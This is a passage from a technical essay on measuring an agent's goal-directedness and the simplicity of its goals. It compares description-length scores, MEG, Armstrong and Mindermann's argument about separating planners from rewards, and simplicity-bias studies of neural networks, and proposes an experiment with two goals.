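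This planner's description grows too long when the mouse keeps revisiting states. Each correct move takes 0.23 bits to record, however often the mouse has made it, so after nine visits to every state the table would be shorter again. The cause is the fixed 15% error rate, which is far too high for a mouse that never errs. If we instead treat all error rates ε from 0 to 1 as equally likely beforehand, the probability of n correct moves in a row is the average of (1 − ε)^n, which is 1/(n + 1). Recording the whole run then takes log2(n + 1) bits, or 13.8 bits for 14,520 moves.

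The advantage of describing the mouse by a goal also grows with the size of the environment. In a grid of 100 × 100 cells, the table has about 100 million entries, while "go to the cheese" stays the same length. But a short description that works in every grid is not necessarily a goal. "Always move left" is even shorter, and a mouse that follows it does nothing to reach any particular place. The rival descriptions should therefore include short reactive rules as well as tables.

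### Agents against devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) makes this comparison, starting from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we treat something as having goals when that helps us predict it. The test system moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons, and the paper describes its moves in two ways, giving each description the same prior probability.

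Described as a device, the system chooses each move based on the type of cell directly in front of it and the direction it last moved. Six cell types and four directions give 24 possible contexts. The first move in each context takes two bits to encode, as in the lookup table. If the system repeats that move the next time the context occurs, encoding it takes 1.3 bits, then 1 bit the time after, and less with each further repeat. Described as an agent, the system takes a shortest route to one of the balloons, with an unknown error rate that is averaged out as above.

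The table converts their results from natural-logarithm units to bits.

| Behaviour | As a device | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 26.0 | 54.1 |
| Turns whenever it faces a wall | 29.0 | 65.7 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 26.2 | 16.3 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 120.5 | 103.9 |
| Heads for one balloon, then for another | 93.0 | 43.7 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 204.3 | 207.9 |

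The wall-follower goes straight until it faces a wall and then turns. The reactive rule describes this behavior in less than half as many bits as the best of the four goals. The gap is 36.7 bits, although a posterior that the paper also prints for this case implies 24.9, and the rule is far ahead either way. An observer might say that the wall-follower wants to avoid walls, but that goal wasn't among the hypotheses, so the experiment doesn't show that every goal would do worse than the rule.

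The random walk shows why the comparison needs a third rival, a literal list of the moves. Listing 100 moves at two bits each takes 200 bits, which is shorter than either description. Both descriptions are therefore poor explanations of the walk, and the device's posterior probability of 92% means only that it is the better of the two.

A system can be described as an agent even if it does no planning internally. Orseau and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's policy network, which can play Go well without any search but is still easiest to describe by its goal of winning. In their method, planning adds nothing to an agent's description length, because neither the map nor the planner is counted. They warn that if devices are penalised for computing time and agents are not, everything may start to look like an agent. They suggest counting the length of the goal twice as one remedy.

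### Goals with several stages

Describing the system that changed balloons as an agent with one fixed goal took 132.9 bits, more than describing it as a device. Orseau and colleagues reduced this to 43.7 bits by letting the goal change along the way. But an agent that always does one thing before another may have a single goal with two stages, which a finite-state machine can represent.

Suppose a mouse touches the top left corner before going to the cheese. The machine reads one of three labels at each step: "corner", "cheese" or "elsewhere". A machine with one state needs 3 bits to record which labels earn a reward. A machine with two states has six combinations of state and label, each needing one bit for the next state and one for the reward. That makes 12 bits, 9 more than the one-state machine. Each step towards the corner and away from the cheese takes 4.09 more bits to describe with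 the one-state machine than with the two-state machine, so three such steps justify the second state.

This trade-off is useful for noisy records. The method of Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay looks for the fewest states that satisfy every constraint from the agent's policy. If someone applied it directly to a short trace, a single slip could force an extra state. Under the two-part score, counting the slip as an error adds 4.09 bits, while a second state adds 9, so counting it as an error gives the lower total.

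The number of candidates grows quickly, however. A computer can try all 4,096 possible two-state machines of this kind. The four-state machine for patrolling four rooms takes 48 bits, so it is one of about 280 trillion.

### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, use only the second part of the score. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is the improvement in prediction that a goal gives over guessing at random:

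MEG_U(π) = max over β of the average of Σ [ log π_β(a|s) − log(1/|A|) ]

Here U is the goal, |A| is the number of actions, and the average is over the behaviour of the agent's policy π. The planner π_β is the most random policy that reaches a given level of success at U, and β sets that level. Because β is fitted, a clumsy agent can still count as goal-directed.

In MacDermott and colleagues' simplest example, a mouse has cheese on its left or right and moves towards it 80% of the time. The best-fitting planner also gives that move a probability of 0.8, and MEG is 0.19 in natural-logarithm units, or 0.28 bits. A mouse that always goes to the cheese gets the maximum of one bit, and so does one that always runs away, because β can be negative. They mention that a policy of running away could be given a negative score instead.

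Their experiments use a windy grid of 4 × 10 cells with a cliff along the top and a goal in the top right corner. In one experiment, they enlarged the goal region from one cell to four. For the best policy at each size, they calculated MEG for the true reward, then used a small neural network to search for the reward with the highest MEG.

| Cells in the goal region | MEG for the true reward | MEG for the fitted reward |
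|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

When a goal is easy to reach, reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent was trying. The fitted reward predicts better in the larger regions because the agent always heads for the nearest goal cells, and a reward for those cells alone predicts its route more accurately. In the first row, the search found no reward as good as the true one. MacDermott and colleagues warn that the search may miss the best reward, so it gives only a lower bound.

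In the other experiment, the agent acted partly at random. When its error rate was 0.1, MEG was 2.4 for the true reward and 26.1 for the fitted one, so the fitted reward predicted the policy far better, even though the policy was based on the true one. This is probably because π_β is less likely to make mistakes that lose a lot of reward than ones that lose little, while the agent made errors just as often beside the cliff as elsewhere.

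MEG has no term for the length of the goal, so it must exclude the goal "do exactly what this agent does" in some other way, because that goal would predict any deterministic policy perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues exclude it by defining goals over states rather than actions. They mention penalizing complex goals as an alternative, which would make the measure similar to the two-part score.

In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera compare two ways to produce a policy. One is to draw a reward function at random and find a near-optimal policy for it, and the other is to draw the policy itself at random. Their measure is the ratio

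G(π) = P(π | random reward) / P(π | random policy)

The logarithm of G is the number of bits saved by describing the policy through some reward instead of directly. Calculating either probability would mean going through a huge number of rewards, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier to tell the two kinds of policy apart and convert its output into the ratio.

They tested this on 10,000 random environments with ten states and four actions. A simple logistic regression did about as well as a neural network. The most useful clue was whether the policy stayed in one state forever, which near-optimal policies did less often. They also fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on maths problems, computing the loss on every token, on ten random tokens or on one. A classifier trained on the model's internal activity could still distinguish these three training setups on a second maths dataset.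 This shows that the classifier can detect how sparse the training signal was, but not that it can detect a goal.

### Why simplicity can't separate a goal from a planner

In all these comparisons, the researcher chooses the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann ask in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* what happens if an observer has to infer both the planner and the reward. They have humans in mind, whose mistakes are systematic. Their argument has five steps:

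1. An observer can at best learn the agent's whole policy π. The policy results from applying a planner p to a reward R, so behaviour constrains only the pair. Every reward fits some planner, for example one that ignores the reward and always outputs π.
2. Three degenerate pairs fit any policy. In the first, the reward is zero and the planner ignores it. In the second, the reward is 1 for whatever the agent does, and the planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward. The third reverses the sign of that reward and has a planner that minimises it.
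3. These pairs are about as short as any pair can be. From any pair that fits, a short program can compute π by applying the planner to the reward, and another short program can turn π into each degenerate pair. Each of them therefore exceeds the shortest possible pair by at most a constant.
4. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward leaves the policy unchanged and adds very little length. Simplicity therefore can't distinguish a reward from its opposite.
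5. The pair that people would consider correct is probably longer than the degenerate ones, because it has to describe the agent's biases in detail.

The first four steps hold if the programming language can express these operations briefly, as ordinary languages can. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture the fifth. They support it by pointing to how much detail any account of human bias needs, such as why an irrelevant number affects the price people will pay for chocolate more than the price they will pay for wine. They also point out that people disagree about what counts as rational, and that nobody has found a simple procedure for deriving a person's preferences from behaviour.

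The argument is a problem for scoring by total length even without its fifth step. If the degenerate pairs are only as short as the correct pair, total length still can't identify the correct goal.

Showing that a planner and goal are shorter than the lookup table doesn't answer the argument either. The table is long because it can't exploit patterns, but the planner in the first degenerate pair can be any program. It could contain "go to the cheese" and all the route-finding, leaving the goal empty. The total length would hardly change, but L(goal) would fall to almost zero. So the goal's length isn't well defined until someone decides what belongs to the planner.

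Some obvious fixes fail. Limiting only the reward's length still allows the first pair, and limiting only the planner's length allows the other two. If the planner and reward must have similar lengths, a degenerate pair can still split the policy between its planner and its reward. Armstrong and Mindermann also show that penalizing running time doesn't remove the problem.

### Three replies and what they assume

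The researcher can fix the planner in advance, as in the gridworld example. This excludes the degenerate pairs, but it assumes that the researcher knows what kinds of mistakes the agent makes. Suppose a mouse wants cheese but can only detect it within three cells, and goes to the corner to wait when it detects none. If the fixed planner has perfect vision, each step towards the corner adds 4.09 bits of evidence against the cheese whenever the two goals call for different moves. If most of the cheese is far away, the score will strongly favour the corner, which is the wrong goal.

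Another reply is to observe the agent in many environments, but this works only if the planner stays the same across them and the researcher knows roughly what it is. New mazes can distinguish goals that coincide in the old ones, and they make memorised tables longer. But the degenerate pairs reproduce the agent's whole policy, so they also fit its behaviour in every new maze.

The remaining reply is to look inside the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who has a strong hand against Bob and decides to call. She may want to win money and have judged her chances from the cards. Or she may want Bob to win and have judged from his confident manner that he will. She calls in both cases, but uses a different algorithm to decide. To use that difference, an observer must know that the variable that seems to represent Bob's behaviour really does. With a neural network,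 the observer must establish what its internal activity represents. Experiments such as swapping the maze mouse's cheese channels answer only part of that question.

How much the argument matters depends on the purpose. Armstrong and Mindermann worry about a machine that infers what a person wants and then pursues it, so mistaking a reward for its opposite would be disastrous. Someone who only wants to predict whether a trained mouse will go to the corner or to the cheese doesn't need to tell a reward from its opposite, because a planner that maximises cheese and one that minimises its absence predict the same moves everywhere. But a claim that the mouse's goal is simple depends on the division between planner and goal, so the argument applies to it in full.

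### Choices that change the result

Even with a fixed type of planner, its noise level determines how much each step counts. If the planner gives probability 0.97 to its chosen move and 0.01 to each of the others, a step where the goals imply different moves contributes 6.6 bits, and two such steps outweigh the 12-bit prior. If the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.2, each such step contributes one bit, and outweighing the prior takes 13. Averaging over noise levels avoids having to pick one.

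The type of noise matters too. In the gridworld with a discount of 0.98, one step in the wrong direction reduces the mouse's reward by only about 4%. Under a planner like MEG's, which makes an error less often the more reward it loses, such a step would be a common mistake unless β were high. And if a planner always picks the same one of two equally good moves, the other move counts as an error. Many moves by the mouse that treats the grid as a chessboard would then count as errors, although it always follows a shortest path to the corner. Orseau and colleagues' planner avoids this by dividing the probability equally among the best moves.

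Scoring can only identify a goal that is in the set of hypotheses. A mouse that seeks anything yellow will look like a cheese-seeker as long as cheese is the only yellow object. If the set doesn't include "go to something yellow", then "go to the cheese" can get a probability of nearly 100% even though it isn't the mouse's goal.

The choice of vocabulary can reverse which goal the prior favours. If the code has a symbol for cheese but must specify the corner as one of 121 cells, the corner goal could have the longer description. The score would then favour the cheese goal on training levels where the cheese is always in the corner, even though the mouse's behaviour hasn't changed.

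One can reduce the dependence on how each single goal is coded by scoring a whole family of goals at once. A one-part code averages the probability of the actions over the family:

L(actions | family) = −log2 Σ w_k · Π π_k(a|s)

where w_k is the weight of goal k. Take the family "go to cell k", with equal weights for all 121 cells, and a mouse in row 5 that moves up twice. A two-part code has to name one cell, which takes 6.9 bits, and then record the moves, for a total of 7.4 bits. But all 33 cells in the top three rows predict both moves, so the one-part code needs only 2.3 bits. The two-part code spent about five bits on specifying a cell that the behaviour didn't identify.

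For families of models with adjustable parameters, Grünwald describes a refined version that penalizes a family for how many different patterns it can fit. His example is two formulas from psychology, each with two parameters, that relate a light's brightness to its intensity. When researchers generated samples of four points from one formula, the other fitted them better 67% of the time because it is more flexible. Such a penalty could help compare "go to some cell" with "go to some object", but someone still has to decide which goals form a family.

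*Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2025) applies description lengths to the weights of transformers. It proves that some two-part codes are universal, meaning that for any dataset such a code is at most a constant longer than any other two-part code. As with Kolmogorov complexity, that constant matters little for large datasets but could easily exceed 12 bits.

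Their experiment shows that training can find a solution with a much longer description than the shortest one. They trained transformers to compute the parity of a string of bits, using the total length of weights and data as the training objective. A solution they built by hand needed about 870 bits and worked on strings longer than those in training. Training from random weights with the same objective produced a solution of 2.8 million bits, which was also correct on all the training strings but on only 60% of longer ones.

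## Which measures could test a claim about simple goals

Shaw and colleagues' transformer didn't find the shortest solution to parity, but it was trained on only one task. To test whether training selects the simpler of two goals, researchers have to train agents on levels where either goal earns the full reward.

### A test with two goals

Suppose each level of a game contains two figures, and a mouse earns a reward for reaching the correct one. A figure can be filled or empty, red or blue, and round or square. In training, the correct figure is always a filled blue square or a filled red circle, and the wrong one is always an empty blue square or an empty red circle. "Go to the filled figure" then earns exactly as much reward as "go to the figure with an odd number of the three features filled, red and round".

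In the test levels, the mouse must choose between a filled red square and an empty red square. The filled one has two of the three features and the empty one has one, so the two goals require different choices. Finding a route is equally hard for both goals, so the policies for the two goals differ only in the rule for picking a figure.

The test has five steps:

1. Choose a complexity measure, calculate its value for each goal and record the prediction before training any agent.
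2. Train many agents from different random seeds, using only levels where both goals earn the same reward.
3. Check that each agent earns nearly the maximum reward, and report how many don't.
4. Run the agents on the test levels and count how many pursue each goal. An agent that has memorised the training figures may pursue neither, so this needs a third category.
5. Repeat the test with other pairs of goals.

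If a goal's probability halves with each extra bit of length, and the odd-number goal is 3 bits longer than the filled-figure goal, agents should choose the filled figure at odds of 8 to 1, or in 89% of runs. Twenty agents are enough to distinguish this from an even split. At least 15 of the 20 would choose the filled figure 98% of the time at those odds, but only 2% of the time if both goals were equally likely.

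Small errors in the measured lengths can change the predicted odds a lot. If the true gap could be anywhere from 0 to 6 bits, the predicted odds could be anywhere from 1:1 to 64:1. A gap of 50 bits avoids this problem, but then the simpler goal should win every time, and any measure that ranks the goals in the same order would predict that too. Testing many pairs with small gaps is more informative because it can show whether the odds grow with the gap.

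In step 4, one can identify an agent's goal by how well each candidate goal predicts the agent's actions, as in a two-part score, but without counting the goal's length. Counting length would assign agents whose actions don't clearly favor one goal to the simpler goal, which would bias the test toward confirming the claim.

### What each measure can contribute

| Measure | What it measures | Direction of error | Depends on | Can it separate two goals? |
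|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed action log | Record | Too high for the log, either way for the policy | Compressor, rounding, environment | No |
| Compressed policy table | Policy | Too high | Order of states, compressor | Only through their policies |
| State-action information | Policy's use of the state | Usually too high | Weighting of states | No |
| Sensitivity | Policy's response to small changes | Not a bound on description length | Input format, type of change | No |
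| Smallest reproducing model | Policy | Too high | Model family, tolerance, states | Through the smallest policy for each |
| Local learning coefficient | Mechanism | Either way | Reward, sampler settings | Only with a trained network for each |
| Size of fine-tuning update | Change to a pretrained model | Too high | Pretrained model, adapter, threshold | Yes, if researchers can train each goal |
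| Examples or prequential bits | What a learner has to be told | Either way | Learner, order of examples | Yes, with demonstrations of each goal |
| Circuit size | Mechanism | Either way | Ablation, task, threshold | Not so far |
| Reward description length | Goal | Too high | Language, available concepts | Yes |
| Two-part score | Goal plus the behaviour it leaves unexplained | Either way | Code, planner, set of goals | Yes, where they predict different actions |

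The description length of the reward is the obvious choice for step 1, because researchers can calculate it before any training. But using a different description language can easily change it by 3 bits. A language with a single symbol for "odd number of features" could give the two goals in the example equally long descriptions.

The smallest reproducing model, the size of the update and the number of prequential bits depend less on an invented language. To use them, researchers would first train separate agents on each goal, in levels where the goals differ. The values would then reflect how hard it is for a network to pursue each goal competently, so a result supporting the simplicity claim would be at least as much about policies as about goals.

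### Where the measures disagree

The choice of measure matters because different measures rank even very small policies differently. The next table includes three measures from *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018), applied here to the ten-bit policies. The Lempel-Ziv measure averages the number of phrases in a policy's table read forwards and backwards, then multiplies that average by the logarithm of the table's length. Generalisation complexity is the share of single-bit flips that change the action plus the share of two-bit flips that do. The critical sample ratio is the share of states in which at least one single-bit flip changes the action.

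| Measure | First bit | Parity | Random table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest program | one line | one line | about 1,019 bits |
| Log of 10,000 actions | about 10,000 bits | about 10,000 bits | about 10,000 bits |
| Lempel-Ziv, numerical order | 30 bits | 190 bits | about 1,000 bits |
| State-action information | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Average sensitivity | 1 | 10 | about 5 |
| Generalisation complexity | 0.3 | 1 | about 1 |
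| Critical sample ratio | 1 | 1 | about 1 |
| Smallest decision tree | 2 leaves | 1,024 leaves | several hundred leaves |
| Smallest finite-state machine | 3 states | 2 states | over 100 states |

Parity can rank as the simplest of the three, the most complex, or in between, depending on the measure. Generalisation complexity can't separate it from the random table, because flipping two bits never changes parity but changes the random table's action about half the time. *A measure for the complexity of Boolean functions* uses parity as the starting point for generating very complex functions, while random functions score about 0.5 on its single-flip measure.

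The local learning coefficient, the update size and the circuit size have no fixed values here because they depend on the network that computes the policy. Using the reward description length leads to the same conclusions as using the shortest program if each policy's reward is 1 for the action listed in that policy's table.

The Lempel-Ziv complexity of parity falls from 190 bits to 30 when the inputs are listed in Gray code order. This is a counterexample to the claim by Valle Pérez and colleagues that input order has a negligible effect on Lempel-Ziv complexity as long as the order is simple.

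Researchers could test these measures on policies where they disagree. The majority and parity policies each take one line of code, but their average sensitivities are 2.5 and 10. The two policies choose the same action in 386 of the 1,024 states, so researchers could train networks on those states and test them on the other 638. If most networks followed majority in the test states, low sensitivity would explain what training favours better than short program length does.

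### Do the measures agree on trained agents?

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have correlated several of these measures across one set of trained agents. The most similar studies measure closely related quantities or examine networks that aren't agents.

*Maximum Total Correlation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rounds agents' states and actions to one decimal place and compresses them with the standard compressor bzip2. It also trains a model to predict the agents' actions several steps ahead. Both methods measure regularity in the record of behaviour, so even perfect agreement between them would not be evidence about the network or the goal. Hosseinkhan Boucher and colleagues calculated four versions of a single measure, their product of layer norms, for 50 trained policies.

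Studies of networks that aren't agents conflict on whether the local learning coefficient is related to compressibility. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) compressed language models from the Pythia family by several methods, such as storing weights less precisely, and found that estimates based on the coefficient correlated closely with how far the models could be compressed. *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025) found no relationship between the two in small networks trained on simple tasks. The models, tasks and compression methods all differ, so each result could hold in its own setting. For now, one can't assume that an agent's network will compress to a small size if its coefficient is low.

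Valle Pérez and colleagues compared five measures on the same functions: the three described above, the balance of zeros and ones, and the size of the shortest Boolean formula. All five correlated with one another, but they differed in which regularities they could detect. The functions came from networks with random weights, which rarely compute anything like parity, so the measures can agree strongly on this sample and still disagree as they do in the table.

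### Simple functions in random networks

To produce that sample, Valle Pérez and colleagues drew the weights of a small network 100 million times and counted how often each function appeared. The network had seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one output, so each function is a table of 128 bits. They compared the frequencies with an upper bound from algorithmic information theory:

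P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

Here P(f) is the probability that random weights compute the function f, K(f) is its Lempel-Ziv complexity, and a and b are constants that don't depend on f. The functions that appeared often all had low complexity. The probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude, an estimate based on the shape of the distribution.

The constant a determines how much each bit matters. With a = 1, a 3-bit gap changes the bound by a factor of 8. With a = 0.5, the factor is only 2.8. If probabilities followed the bound exactly, that would mean 74% of runs instead of 89%, and telling the two apart reliably would take about 70 agents. The value of a changes with the complexity measure and the network, so the 8-to-1 prediction, which assumes a = 1, needs its own evidence. Lempel-Ziv complexity is also too coarse to measure a 3-bit gap, because it changes in steps of 3.5 bits for a 128-bit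 table.

A more basic limitation is that the bound is one-sided, so it rules out common complex functions but allows rare simple ones. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (Dingle, Valle Pérez and Louis, 2019) gives an example from biology, where the same bound applies to the shapes that random RNA sequences fold into. Two shapes that both have a complexity of 21.4 bits differ about 560-fold in probability, because one has several single bonds, which are hard to form. With a = 1, that difference is as large as the effect of a 9-bit gap in complexity, and it would easily reverse a prediction based on a 3-bit gap.

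In the extreme case of a single artificial neuron, no choice of weights computes parity, so parity has probability zero despite its short program. *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications* (2022) describes such simple but rare outputs as a weakness in the bound's predictive ability.

Dingle and colleagues also show that these exceptions have little combined probability. Outputs at least Δ bits below the bound have a total probability of roughly 2^(1−Δ) or less, up to a constant factor, which is about 0.2% for Δ = 10. A function produced by random weights is therefore usually close to the bound. But this doesn't help much with two goals that researchers picked in advance, since either could be an exception.

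Random networks might also favour simple functions only because they favour lopsided ones, which give the same output for nearly every input. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) points out that a simple function need not be lopsided. For example, 0101... is very simple but perfectly balanced. Valle Pérez and colleagues tested this explanation by training networks only on balanced functions. The networks still made more errors on new inputs when the function was more complex, so lopsidedness can't be the whole explanation.

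### From random weights to trained ones

How often a function appears in random networks matters for the simplicity claim only if it predicts which functions training finds. Mingard, Rees and colleagues tested this in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), using a design much like the one needed for goals. They trained networks on 64 of the 128 possible inputs until the networks made no errors on those 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit those inputs, and they differ only on the other 64. The training data therefore can't determine which of these functions a network learns, just as reward can't determine which of two goals an agent learns if both earn the same amount.

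They also weakened the bias by drawing the initial weights from a wider distribution, which made simple functions less dominant among random networks. They trained 1,000 networks per target function from each distribution. With the narrow distribution, the function that networks learned most often was typically simpler than the target. With the wide one, networks typically learned functions more complex than the target and did much worse on new inputs when the target was simple.

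Mingard and colleagues also predicted the complexity of the learned functions by multiplying the probability of each complexity level in random networks by the chance that functions at that level fit the training data. The prediction matched the main trends for both distributions. This is the best evidence so far that a complexity measure can help predict which of several equally good solutions a network will learn, although the networks were small and learned from labelled examples, not rewards.

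Extending the method to agents would be difficult. A policy is also a function, so one could in principle count how often random weights produce a policy that seeks the corner or one that seeks the cheese. But the mouse's table has 14,520 entries, and no feasible sample of random networks is likely to contain one that seeks the cheese competently. An agent's policy also affects which states it trains on, whereas Mingard and colleagues fixed the training inputs.

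Their results also show why a claim about one simple goal differs from a claim about simple goals in general. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. In the networks with narrow initial weights, each complex function's lower probability almost exactly cancelled this growth, so random weights were about equally likely to produce any level of complexity. With wide initial weights, the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as probable as the average function, yet most networks computed complex ones. *Exploring simplicity bias in 1D dynamical systems* (2024) makes the same distinction for physical models.

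Suppose one goal takes 10 bits to state and 1,024 rival goals take 20 bits each. If a goal's probability is proportional to 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, the short goal is 1,024 times as likely as any single rival but only as likely as all the rivals combined. Anyone arguing that training will produce a simple goal therefore has to count the alternative goals as well as measure their lengths.

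### When the measure comes from the same learner

A preference for goals with short prequential codes may show only that a network learns what is easy for it to learn, which is close to what Carlsmith calls trivial simplicity.

This charge of circularity is fair if someone infers a goal's complexity from the fact that the network learned that goal rather than another. It is much weaker if researchers first measure each goal's complexity in a separate network, as Marty and colleagues did for competing features of handwritten digits.

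According to Marty and colleagues' theory, a network trained on N examples behaves as if it chose the feature with the lowest total of

L(feature) + N · (average bits per label, given the feature)

L is the description length measured in networks trained on that feature alone. A more complex but more accurate feature should replace a simpler one when N exceeds the difference in their L divided by the number of bits the more complex feature saves per label.

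In one experiment, a digit's colour matched the label 75% of the time and its shape always did. Encoding each label therefore takes 0.81 bits given only the colour, and none given the shape. If the shape rule took 400 bits more to describe than the colour rule (an invented figure), the network should switch from colour to shape at about 490 examples.

In another experiment, 15% of the labels disagreed with the digit, and colour alone did not help predict the label. Colour and a watermark together predicted it perfectly, but the network first had to memorise 50 watermarks for each of two groups of images. Networks relied on the digit's shape at moderate amounts of data and switched to the watermarks at large amounts. The theory also predicts that networks switch later when there are more watermarks to memorise.

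The predicted and observed switching points matched closely, but the match is only partly evidence about simplicity. Many of the experiments varied how well a feature predicted the label, which moves the switching point even if the complexities stay the same. The experiments that varied the number of watermarks test simplicity more directly.

If two goals earn the same reward, the more complex one saves no bits, so the theory predicts that the agent will learn the simpler one however long it trains. Marty and colleagues didn't test that case, and they used small image classifiers, with three to ten runs for each amount of data.

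A further check would be to measure the lengths in one type of network and use them to predict the choices of another. If the predictions held, the measure would reflect more than the biases of a single architecture.

### Four rival explanations

Suppose 18 of 20 mice go to the filled figure. Before attributing this to the goal's simplicity, researchers have to rule out explanations based on its salience, how often it was rewarded, how fast the mice could learn it, or the order of training.

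Salience is the most obvious alternative explanation to simplicity, because a filled shape may just stand out more. To control for salience, each of the three features should serve as the simple goal in a third of the runs, and the observation should present all three in the same format. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) builds artificial datasets that set each feature's predictivity (how well it predicts the label) separately from its availability (roughly, how easy it is to extract from the input). A similar method could work for goals.

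Carlsmith describes a case where salience and simplicity lead to opposite predictions. If training selected very strongly for simple goals, and the path it took didn't matter, a model trained to collect gold coins might end up with the goal of maximising hydrogen, provided that was the simplest long-term goal available. He doubts this would happen and expects goals more closely connected to training. Salience might also make a goal simpler for the model to adopt, but Carlsmith notes that this would help the intended goal too, because training makes that goal especially salient.

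Frequent reward is easier to rule out. If the same event satisfies both goals in every training level, the goals earn reward equally often at every stage of training, even while the agent moves at random. This wouldn't hold for a proxy such as picking up a key on the way to a chest, because the agent may get the key many times before it first opens the chest.

Learning speed is harder to separate from simplicity. Researchers can train agents on each goal alone and look for pairs where the goal with the shorter description takes longer to learn. They can also continue training well after the reward stops rising, to see whether an early preference lasts. To test speed as a rival explanation, they need a measure of simplicity such as program length, because a prequential code is already shorter for goals that a network learns faster.

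Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* that the order of training can change which rule a learner adopts, even when the full set of examples stays the same. They had 207 people classify pictures of bugs with three binary features, and for each person they trained a small network on the same sequence of 240 trials. One feature gave the right answer for six of the eight bugs, and the other two were exceptions. The groups differed only in when the exceptions appeared.

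Rubruck and colleagues scored ten candidate strategies against each learner's answers: the full rule with its exceptions, the rule alone, five other one-feature rules, two constant answers and random guessing. All except random guessing had an adjustable error rate, so a learner's occasional mistake didn't rule out a strategy. The table shows the best-fitting strategy in the final test.

| When exceptions appeared | Networks: rule with exceptions | Networks: rule alone | People: rule with exceptions |
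|---|---|---|---|
| More often over time | 51.4% | 19.4% | 65.3% |
| Equally often throughout | 41.3% | 39.7% | 44.4% |
| Less often over time | 29.2% | 58.3% | 19.4% |

Some of this was due to which examples the networks had seen most recently. When Rubruck and colleagues gave every network the same balanced block of trials at the end, the harm from seeing the exceptions early disappeared, but part of the benefit from seeing them late remained. Earlier tasks also had an effect, as networks that had first learned a one-feature rule on other bugs did slightly worse on the exceptions than networks that had first learned a two-feature rule.

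The study doesn't test the simplicity claim, because the simple rule was right for only 75% of the bugs and so earned less than the full rule. The nine strategies other than guessing each had one adjustable number, so they all received the same penalty for complexity. The scoring therefore didn't favour shorter rules, which makes the study a good model for step 4 of the test. Rubruck and colleagues left out blocks without exceptions, because such blocks can't distinguish the strategies. For the mouse and its figures, the order of levels should come from the same random process in every run, and some runs should use a different process to see whether the result changes.
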